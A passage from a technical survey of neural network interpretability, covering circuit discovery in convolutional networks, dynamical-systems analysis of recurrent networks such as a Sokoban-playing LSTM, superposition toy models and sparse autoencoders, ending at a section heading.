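The non-negative numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how much the channel belongs to the fine and smooth groups, and $S_H$ and $S_L$ are the spatial patterns of each group's weights. The two patterns turned out to be nearly mirror images in sign, $S_L \approx -S_H$. Writing $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ for the total activity of each group at position $p$, the detector's input is therefore about

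$$\sum_p S_H(p)\,\big[H(p) - L(p)\big].$$

Suppose $S_H$ is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Fine texture on the left ($H=1$, $L=0$) and a smooth area on the right ($H=0$, $L=1$) give 1 + 1 = 2. The reverse arrangement gives −2, and any uniform texture gives 0 because the two sides cancel. Changing $S_H$ changes the orientation the detector responds to.

Measuring how much fine detail a region contains depends on the nonlinearity between layers. On the row 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the filter [−1, 2, −1] gives values that alternate between −2 and 2 and average zero, the same average as on a flat row. After ReLU the values alternate between 0 and 2 and average 1, so a later layer can add them up to measure the detail.

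Schubert and colleagues tested the two groups separately on artificial textures. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low, mostly regardless of the texture's orientation. The grouping could have been an artefact of Inception V1, which passes its channels through a narrow layer at this point, imposing a structure much like the factorisation. But they recovered similar groups in networks without this bottleneck. They also found high-low frequency units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

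The next layer uses these detectors mainly to detect object boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest weights from the family, eight help detect boundaries. One of the eight combines these inputs with edges and colour contrast, and responds to a change of texture across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer texture.

### How much of the network this covers

In 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of Inception V1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. These figures depend on the group's own judgement of what counts as understanding. He also said that no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

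The researchers chose which circuits to publish, and they chose curves partly because curves are easy to study. This selection is less of a concern for the high-low frequency units, which they found during a systematic survey of the early layers. Still, we cannot infer much from either case about the thousands of units that the group could not explain.

Several things that made curve detectors easier to study are missing in later layers. A program can draw a curve of any radius and angle, but there is no comparable way to vary a dog's neck. Rotated copies are also less useful, because most objects in photographs have a usual way up. Units are also harder to label. Cammarata and colleagues concluded from photographs that one unit in the layer after mixed3b detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, although it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

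There is some causal evidence from deeper layers. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing animal heads and necks caused Inception V1 to misclassify animals facing right. However, the Alignment Newsletter reports that researchers could not find the features that let CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, recognize San Francisco. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows the city, but they found neither a San Francisco unit nor a combination such as "California" plus "city" that would account for this.

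### Automating the search

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. Automated methods replace this labour by scoring each unit or connection. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, keep the connections that matter most to a chosen feature and prune the rest. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies a similar idea to AlexNet's 1,000 output units. Its circuits needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on a measure of how well a circuit substitutes for the original.

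Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, use a few images of a concept to find its circuit. They score the connection between two units by combining the earlier unit's activation with the effect of a small change in that activation on the later unit. They then test the circuit by disrupting its connections or removing its units. In CLIP, removing units gave some protection against misleading text in an image. Such text can make the model classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

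*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) scores links by summing the absolute values of a filter's weights and multiplying by the earlier channel's activity. A high score does not explain what a link computes, because the sum discards the signs and positions of the weights. For a high-low frequency detector, this method would find the right inputs but lose the arrangement that makes the unit respond to a boundary.

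There is also the question of whether the same concept yields the same circuit when the example images change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a discovery method many times on random subsets. For each of 100 ImageNet classes they took 50 images, deleted each image with probability 0.6, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a channel only if the evidence showed that the method would select it in more than 95% of such runs. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the decisions to include or exclude a channel provably stay the same for up to

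$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or swapped images, with 99.9% confidence. Here $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image in 50. Raising $p$ to 0.99 would give a radius of 59, but each run would then have half an image on average.

The measured stability extends beyond the guarantee. Anani and colleagues rediscovered the circuits on different image collections and measured their overlap with the originals by intersection over union, counted in channels. Certified circuits had a relative gain in overlap over uncertified ones of 100% on OOD-CV, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and 85% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard classifiers mislabel. OOD-CV contributed only six classes, however. On ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's classes, both kinds of circuit varied widely.

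The certified circuits were also smaller and apparently more accurate. The table gives the best results for ResNet-101 with every channel outside the circuit removed.

| Images | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, uncertified → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
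| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% → 42% |

The jump from 7% to 94% is suspicious because the test runs each class's circuit only on images assigned to that class. A network that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. The 98% on ImageNet-O raises the same concern, since none of ImageNet's labels is correct for those images. The accuracy figures may therefore partly measure how strongly a circuit is biased towards its own class.

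The units that certification removed suggest that it filters out some accidental cues. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept units that respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped units responded to hands and wrists. But certification can only filter out cues that vary among the example images. If nearly every photograph showed the watch on a wrist, certification would keep the wrist units too.

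## Reading recurrent networks as dynamical systems and as algorithms

A circuit in a convolutional network has a beginning and an end, because each layer has its own weights and an image passes through them once. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and their effect depends on the hidden state from earlier steps. Researchers have therefore studied how the whole hidden state changes from step to step, and looked for a known algorithm that would change it in the same way.

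The first algorithms extracted from recurrent networks were finite-state automata. Barez and colleagues trace today's search for circuits in language models back to this work, by Giles and colleagues in 1992 and Omlin and Giles in 1996. A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. Two states are enough to track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s, because a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If a trained network's hidden states fall into two clusters, and every 1 moves the network from one cluster to the other, this table explains how the network does the task.

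But some tasks require tracking a quantity that varies continuously, such as a running total. Clusters are poorly suited to this, because representing the quantity more precisely requires more of them.

### Fixed points and their eigenvalues

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked instead for hidden states at which the network stops moving. If the update is $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x)$, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $f(h^*, x) = h^*$. A small displacement $\delta$ from it evolves almost linearly:

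$$\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big|_{h^*}.$$

The eigenvectors of $J$ are directions along which this update only scales a displacement, multiplying it at each step by a number called the eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate.

A single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$ shows how this produces memory. Without input, zero is a fixed point with eigenvalue $w$. If $w$ is 0.5, a small value halves at every step. If $w$ is 0.999, it takes 693 steps to halve, for the same reason that a forget gate near 1 preserves a stored value. A unit with an eigenvalue near 1 therefore adds up small inputs and holds the total. In a larger network, a row of fixed points, called a line attractor, can do the same. The eigenvalue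 is close to 1 along the row and smaller in every other direction, so the state stays wherever inputs have pushed it along the row but returns to the row if pushed off it.

At $w = 1.5$ the unit stores one bit instead. Displacements from zero now grow until the unit settles near 0.86 or −0.86. The eigenvalue at these two fixed points is 0.39, so small disturbances die out. A single input pulse has to exceed 1.29 to flip the unit from −0.86 to 0.86, and after a smaller pulse the unit returns to −0.86.

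Running a large network until it settles finds only its stable fixed points. To find the others, Sussillo and Barak wrote the network in continuous time as $\dot{x} = F(x)$ and minimised

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

from many starting states that the network visits during its task. This quantity is zero only at fixed points. Where it is small but not zero, the state moves so slowly that a linear description can still work. (In continuous time, the eigenvalue that indicates memory is 0 rather than 1, because $F$ measures the change in the state.)

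Sussillo and Barak first applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained as a three-bit memory. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three channels, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its channel. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Most of the others were saddle points, unstable in only one direction. When they gradually increased a pulse that should flip one bit, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. The one-unit switch works the same way, with zero as its saddle.

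A second network had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each input had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the fixed point's unstable eigenvalues closely predicted the frequency, even though the network's state circled far from it.

A third network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. It had only two true fixed points but a sheet of slow points, with two nearly neutral directions at each. The state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter during a trial. As a test, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each slow point. After a new pulse, these systems stored the pulse accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but shifted the previous value into the older slot less accurately, with an error of 0.074.

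Sussillo and Barak kept the tasks simple on purpose, and left open whether the method would help with problems that need more dimensions.

### How a Sokoban network plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network with a much harder task, playing the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers say that, as far as they know, theirs is the most detailed description of any network this complex.

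The network has three recurrent (LSTM) layers that use 3×3 convolutions in place of matrix multiplications, so each channel of the hidden state is a map of the board. The layers run in sequence three times before every move. Training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels but no model of how moves change the board. Earlier studies had suggested that the network plans ahead. Letting it process the first image ten times before moving raised its solve rate by 4.7%, and simple classifiers, or probes, could predict future moves from its activations.

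Taufeeque and colleagues found the plan without a classifier by inspecting all 96 hidden-state channels. They identified 59 that hold the plan, which they call path channels. Twenty follow boxes, ten follow the agent, and 29 combine several directions. High activation of a box-right channel at a square means that a box there will later move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover the moves after that, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets and other objects, eight represent the next move, and 21 have no label.

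To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current image. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%. The test measures only reliance on memory, so a small drop doesn't mean that a group is unimportant. The other 37 include the next-move channels, which the network needs but can recompute at every step.

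Taufeeque and colleagues also used the channels' labels to edit them so that the agent would take a different action from the one the network had chosen. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. They attribute the lower figure to moves in which the agent was pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels have no effect on those moves. The earlier probes did worse, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, apparently because they also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

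The labels are still approximate. A linear combination of board contents and actual future moves correlated at 0.66 with the box-movement channels and 0.51 with the agent-movement channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds, since such a fit can't capture alternatives the network represented and then discarded.

The weights show how the plan forms:

- Kernels that read the image activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
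- Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a box on square 1 of a row has to reach square 6, the box-right channel might start with activity at squares 1 and 5. After two extensions, the two segments meet at square 3.
- Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight.
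- Walls produce negative activations, which stop the extension. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along a dead end and erase it, which lets another route grow.
- Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so the strongest one wins.

Several interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at a wall positive, the plan went through the wall. Across many levels, such edits prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The account also implies that the network settles on whichever path connects first, even if another is shorter. To test this, they started the network with two unfinished paths of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it settled on the longer one.

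Plans also fade with distance, much as a memory fades when its eigenvalue is slightly below 1. The network trained on 10×10 boards and fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. Multiplying its recurrent kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25, but larger factors can trap the plan in a loop.

The network carries its plan mostly in the hidden state rather than in the cell state, the LSTM's dedicated memory. Fixing the forget gate at its average value reduced performance by only 2.7%, and fixing the cell state the same way reduced it by 21.3%, but with the hidden state fixed, the network could not solve a single level. So the cells with nearly open forget gates that Karpathy and colleagues found in text models are only one way for an LSTM to remember.

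Four more training runs produced path channels and extension kernels of the same kind, and most of the networks showed the same suppression between directions. This comparison relied on an automatic labelling method that agreed only moderately with the manual labels for box and agent channels (F1 score of 73.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

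### Adding numbers on a circle

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, studied a plain recurrent network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, it answered the rest correctly.

The network represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos\omega_k a$ and $\sin\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is a function frequency, which sets how many times the point goes round as $a$ runs through its range. Adding $b$ turns the point further, and passing 113 has no effect on the angle, so the remainder comes for free. The final hidden state contains $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$. To score a possible answer $c$, the output layer can combine them as

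$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)\cos\omega_k c + \sin\omega_k(a+b)\sin\omega_k c = \cos\omega_k(a+b-c),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer.

With one frequency, the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is tiny, because some wrong answer always scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. The network uses six frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores almost as well as the right one at one frequency does worse at others. Using several frequencies also makes the network robust to damage. Removing any one frequency from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three reduced it to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance. Removing the frequencies only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

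Other training runs gave the same structure with six to eight frequencies. The middle step is less well supported than the rest, although Rangamani calls the result a complete description. The final hidden state fits the predicted cosines and sines with relative errors below 2%, which shows that it encodes the angle of the sum but not how the tanh units compute that angle. Rangamani found no clear match between individual components of the recurrent weights and the frequencies.

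### Memories stored by size

In the examples so far, each stored quantity has had its own channel or direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are related to LSTMs but have a single state vector, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them.

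The decimal number 372 shows how several items can share one direction. It stores three digits on a single line, at different scales. Changing the 7 to a 5 means subtracting 2 × 10, and reading the 7 means first taking away the hundreds. The small GRUs store symbols in a similar way. Their gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each position gets its own scale. To replace symbol $A$ with $B$ at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues changed the hidden state to

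$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A),$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are learned vectors for the symbols and $s_j$ is a learned scale for the position. They call this an onion representation, because reading one symbol requires peeling off the others.

They arrived at it only after two other hypotheses had failed for the smallest networks. The first was that each position has its own subspace, or set of directions, and the second was that each pair of neighbouring symbols has one. They tested each hypothesis by editing the hidden state accordingly and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence.

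| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits succeed: subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edits succeed: subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits succeed: scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The subspace search worked on small control networks that don't receive their own previous outputs as input, so the zeros don't mean that it can't work on small networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough room, which fits the table. But on the two smallest networks, a method that looks only for directions would find almost nothing in a hidden state that holds the whole sequence.

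### Do other networks learn the same solution?

If each training run finds a different solution, a description of one network is little help in understanding others. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported varied solutions for each of its tasks. They fell into a handful of types, which differed in how the networks extrapolated beyond their training data. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise describes networks that share a task and a loss but switch between rhythms by different mechanisms.

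In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including one that requires remembering several bits, like Sussillo and Barak's. They compared the networks' weights (ignoring the order of units), their dynamics (ignoring rotations), and their errors on trials longer than those in training.

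Harder tasks, such as storing more bits at once, made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. So an account of how the hidden state moves may apply to other networks even when an account of individual weights doesn't. Wider networks were more alike in all three respects, but only when Huang and colleagues held constant how strongly training reshapes the internal representation. They note that widening a network under ordinary training can make the dynamics less alike. They measured average distances, which don't reveal how many distinct solutions exist.

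Networks may also agree because of how people train them. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed a linear network that receives a value and must output it after a delay. If the only cost is the size of the weights, the best recurrent matrix is

$$W = \alpha\,cc^\top,$$

where $c$ is the direction that the output reads. For all but short delays, $\alpha$ is just below 1, which gives a single slow direction much like a line attractor. They show that ordinary training from small initial weights leads to a similar solution. If the cost is activity instead, the best networks pass the value along a chain of many directions and amplify it shortly before the output needs it. The directions in which activity varies most are then not the ones with the most influence on the output, so a plot of the largest variations,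 the usual way to picture hidden states, could be misleading.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds alternative solutions by penalising each new network for activity that resembles that of earlier ones. On every task tested, the new networks stored information in changing patterns of activity rather than at fixed or slow points, so fixed-point analysis would miss how they store it. Some performed better than standard networks under difficult new conditions.

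### Why these networks were readable

In each case, the researchers could list in advance what a solution would have to store: three bits, two pulse heights, a sum, a sequence of symbols or a route for each box. Often they also had a candidate algorithm. Other researchers had already found the circular method of addition in a small transformer, and textbooks describe the parts of a search algorithm. The Sokoban network was also easier to interpret because its channels are maps of the board, which a person can compare directly with the level.

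Nobody has a comparable list for a network trained on ordinary text or photographs, and the experience of Csordás and colleagues shows that a wrong guess about the format can easily hide information that is present. Language models are more complex than the Sokoban network, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most of the algorithms explained in them so far are simpler than the Sokoban network's. The main possible exception they name is a large collection of explanations, each valid only for the prompt it came from.

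Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks produce more similar dynamics, which is some reason for optimism because one successful analysis might cover many networks. But they made tasks harder mainly by adding copies of the same problem or lengthening delays, so they still knew which variables to look for.

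## Why composed layers resist reading: theory

Without a list of what a network trained on photographs has to store, we have to explain the network from its weights and activations. Theory gives several reasons to expect this to be hard. A deeper layer's weights act on the outputs of earlier units, whose roles depend on the random initialization. A layer may represent more features than it has units, and a deep unit may represent millions of interchangeable patterns. Even in a network small enough to search exhaustively, several contradictory explanations can fit equally well. Most of these results come from simplified models or tiny networks, so a major question is how far they apply to real ones.

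### Weights in a random basis

Two networks with the same design and training data can compute nearly the same function with weights that look unrelated. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trace this to how each layer depends on the one before it. First-layer weights multiply pixels, which have the same meaning in every network. Second-layer weights multiply the outputs of first-layer units, whose roles depend on their random initial weights. Guth and Ménard think this variation is largely why people call neural networks black boxes.

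The shuffling can go beyond a change in the order of the units. Suppose a layer has two units, and one image produces the activations $\phi = (2, 1)$ in one network and $\phi' = (0.4, 2.2)$ in another. The second vector is a rotation of the first:

$$\phi' = A\phi, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A next-layer unit with weights $w = (1, 0)$ outputs 2 in the first network, but with the same weights it would output 0.4 in the second. To output 2 in the second network, the unit needs weights $w' = Aw = (0.6, 0.8)$, since 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2. Someone comparing the weights would conclude that one unit uses a single input and the other combines two, although both compute the same output.

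Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, explain why a rotation should relate the two layers. They measure how similar a layer's responses to images $x$ and $x'$ are with an average over its $d$ units:

$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x').$$

If each unit's weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, this average settles to the same value in every sufficiently wide network. If two networks agree on the average for every pair of images, their activations can differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best rotation is $A = UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the average of $\phi'(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over many images. Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $S$ only stretches.

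Guth and colleagues' rainbow model extends this to every layer. It assumes that the weights of successive layers depend on each other only through these rotations, and that the units within a layer are drawn independently once the earlier layers are fixed. They prove that wide networks of this kind all compute nearly the same function.

They tested a stricter version on scattering networks, which have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to mix channels. In this version, the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. From one network trained on CIFAR-10, they kept the covariances of the weights, which record how weights vary together across units. They then drew new random weights with the same covariances, rotating each layer to match the one before. The trained network scored 92%, and the random replacement scored 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. So most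 of what this network had learned was in the statistics of its units, and no individual unit was needed. Training had mostly stretched the initial random weights along a few directions, and undoing the stretch nearly recovered them.

The evidence for ordinary networks is weaker. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, rotated activations from different training runs grew more alike as the networks got wider, except in the last few layers, where the mismatch remained about as large as the activations. The Gaussian version failed on ImageNet at practical widths. It also can't produce the frequency and orientation preferences that standard convolutional networks learn in their spatial filters. So at least some units in ordinary networks probably have roles of their own, as the comparison of AlexNet's units with random mixtures suggested.

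The random basis is also the easiest obstacle in this section to deal with. The rotation removes it when comparing two networks, and the circuits researchers avoided it by labelling one layer's units before interpreting the weights that connect them to the next layer. But alignment shows only that two networks do similar things, not what those things are. Guth and Ménard concede that the learned channel directions are hard to visualise and interpret even after alignment.

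### Five features in two dimensions

Labelling units first works only if units have labels, and many respond to unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network in which they could watch it happen. The network compresses $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ hidden values $h$ and then tries to recover them:

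$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Given five features of different importance, a network with two hidden dimensions represented more of them as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

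The pentagon works as follows. Take five directions of length 1, 72 degrees apart, and turn on only the first feature. The readout for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the hidden vector, so the five readouts are

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31.$$

The last four are interference, since those features are absent. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 brings the two small positive ones to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature from 1 to 0.69. Using directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45 would restore the active feature to 1, but a feature at half strength would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

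When the first and third features are on together, the readouts are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and only the second feature remains after the bias and ReLU. The output therefore shows a feature that is absent and neither of the two that are present. A better decoder would not help, because the second feature alone at 62% strength produces exactly the same hidden vector. When all five features are fully on, the hidden vector is zero, the same as when all five are off.

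Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If the features are independent, two or more are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, 8% at 90% and 0.1% at 99%. The nonlinearity matters as well. If feature $i$ alone is fully active, its interference with feature $j$, whose importance is $I_j$, adds to the loss

$$I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 \quad\text{without ReLU,}\qquad I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2 \quad\text{with it.}$$

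Without ReLU, any overlap between features increases the loss, and Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, negative overlaps don't increase the loss, and adding a negative bias keeps small positive overlaps from increasing it too.

How much a layer can hold depends on how it is read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must be nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the fewest features that could have produced the activations, can recover them from a layer whose width is roughly proportional to that number. For some families of sparse logical tasks, a network also needs more width to compute the answers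 than a layer needs to hold them.

Some features may have no direction, in which case even a perfect method for recovering directions would not find them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy network with equally important features and describes a partial phase in which the network leaves out some features even though the directions of the others overlap.

How much of this happens in real networks is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly peculiar to their toy. In the toy they chose the features, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a trained classifier. Polysemantic units don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to each other, with no overlap at all, also produce polysemantic units if their directions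 don't line up with the units. (They also list adversarial vulnerability among the things superposition might explain.)

### Sparse autoencoders and what they recover

If superposition is the problem, a natural remedy is to search for the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

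$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(a) \ge 0.$$

Here $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(a)$ is how strongly it is present in $a$. A standard training method minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i(a)$, which pushes most $f_i(a)$ to zero on any given input.

The penalty reflects a guess that features seldom occur together. In the pentagon example, the penalty for the ambiguous hidden vector is 0.62λ if the autoencoder attributes it to the second feature and 2λ if it attributes it to the first and third. The autoencoder will therefore attribute it to the second feature, which is wrong whenever the other two were present.

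In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the circuits researchers had studied, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer. Some of the recovered features detected curves at orientations that no single unit covers. Gorton confirmed this with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Other features separated the different patterns that a single unit responds to. One unit that researchers had been unable to classify contributed to features for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrast and for more complex stripe-like patterns. Another unit, which responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

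One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The double-curve feature shrank, and the two single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features a layer appears to contain depend on the size of the penalty the researcher picks.

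Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The examples concern what the features respond to, and Gorton does not test whether later layers use them. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch, but autoencoders trained on a whole layer showed many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers and concludes that understanding the network as a whole needs more work.

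Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions belong to the network. Autoencoders can also score well while splitting one of the network's features into several. And the network may not use a feature that people can describe accurately in words, as ablation showed for single units.

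I don't think these failures undo Gorton's curve features, which passed a more specific test than a general score.

### Interchangeable patterns

Even with the right directions, we still need to know what a deep feature is built from. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this with an artificial task, the random hierarchy model. Each class label can be written as any of $m$ groups of $s$ high-level features. Each of those features can be written as any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels, down to an input of $s^L$ symbols. The $m$ groups that stand for the same thing are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the label. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different things.

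With pairs ($s=2$), three levels, eight classes, eight features at each level and eight synonyms for each, 192 rules generate about 16.8 million inputs, or 2.1 million per class. A list of every input that activates a class unit would be useless to a reader, but a short description is possible using the intermediate features.

A network can learn the task by the same route. Once it treats synonymous pairs at the bottom as identical, each pair acts as one symbol and the input shrinks from eight symbols to four. Doing this twice more leaves the label. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks needed about

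$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

training examples to do this, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In the example that is 4,096, or 0.02% of all possible inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number proportional to the whole set of possible inputs.

The formula comes from estimating how much data is needed to detect synonyms. Within each class, synonyms appear equally often, while other groups usually differ in frequency. With $v$ features per level, the typical relative difference in frequency is about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$. A training set of $P$ examples contains a given group in a given class and position about $P/(n_c m v)$ times, so the relative error in that count is about $[P/(n_c m v)]^{-1/2}$. The error falls below the difference once $P$ exceeds $n_c m^L$.

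Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether networks learn synonyms by swapping them in the input and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. The change dropped at the training-set size at which the networks began to classify well. The lowest-level synonyms became interchangeable from the second layer onward, the next level's from the third, and so on.

The task is an example of a compositionally sparse function, which consists of many steps with only a few inputs each. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues for the result that deep networks can represent such functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones. This helps explain why depth is useful, but training won't necessarily find the compact network. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is compositionally sparse, since eight bits need only seven two-input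 steps. Yet gradient-based training can't learn it efficiently, because no small group of bits helps predict the answer. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the corresponding correlations from their own task by making every group equally common in every class, deep networks in many cases performed close to chance, even after training on over 90% of the possible inputs.

Parts of a photograph overlap, move around and can be ambiguous, while every symbol in the model has a fixed place and a single meaning. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 should need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they had to assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and the estimated range is so wide that the real number would probably fall within it anyway. The model is better evidence for how a hierarchy could be learnable than for how many levels or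 synonyms real images have.

It does suggest studying deep units by measuring which substitutions leave a unit's response unchanged. This would directly test which inputs produce the same response, whereas pictures of what excites the unit most show only a few of them.

### Too many circuits, and too many that fit

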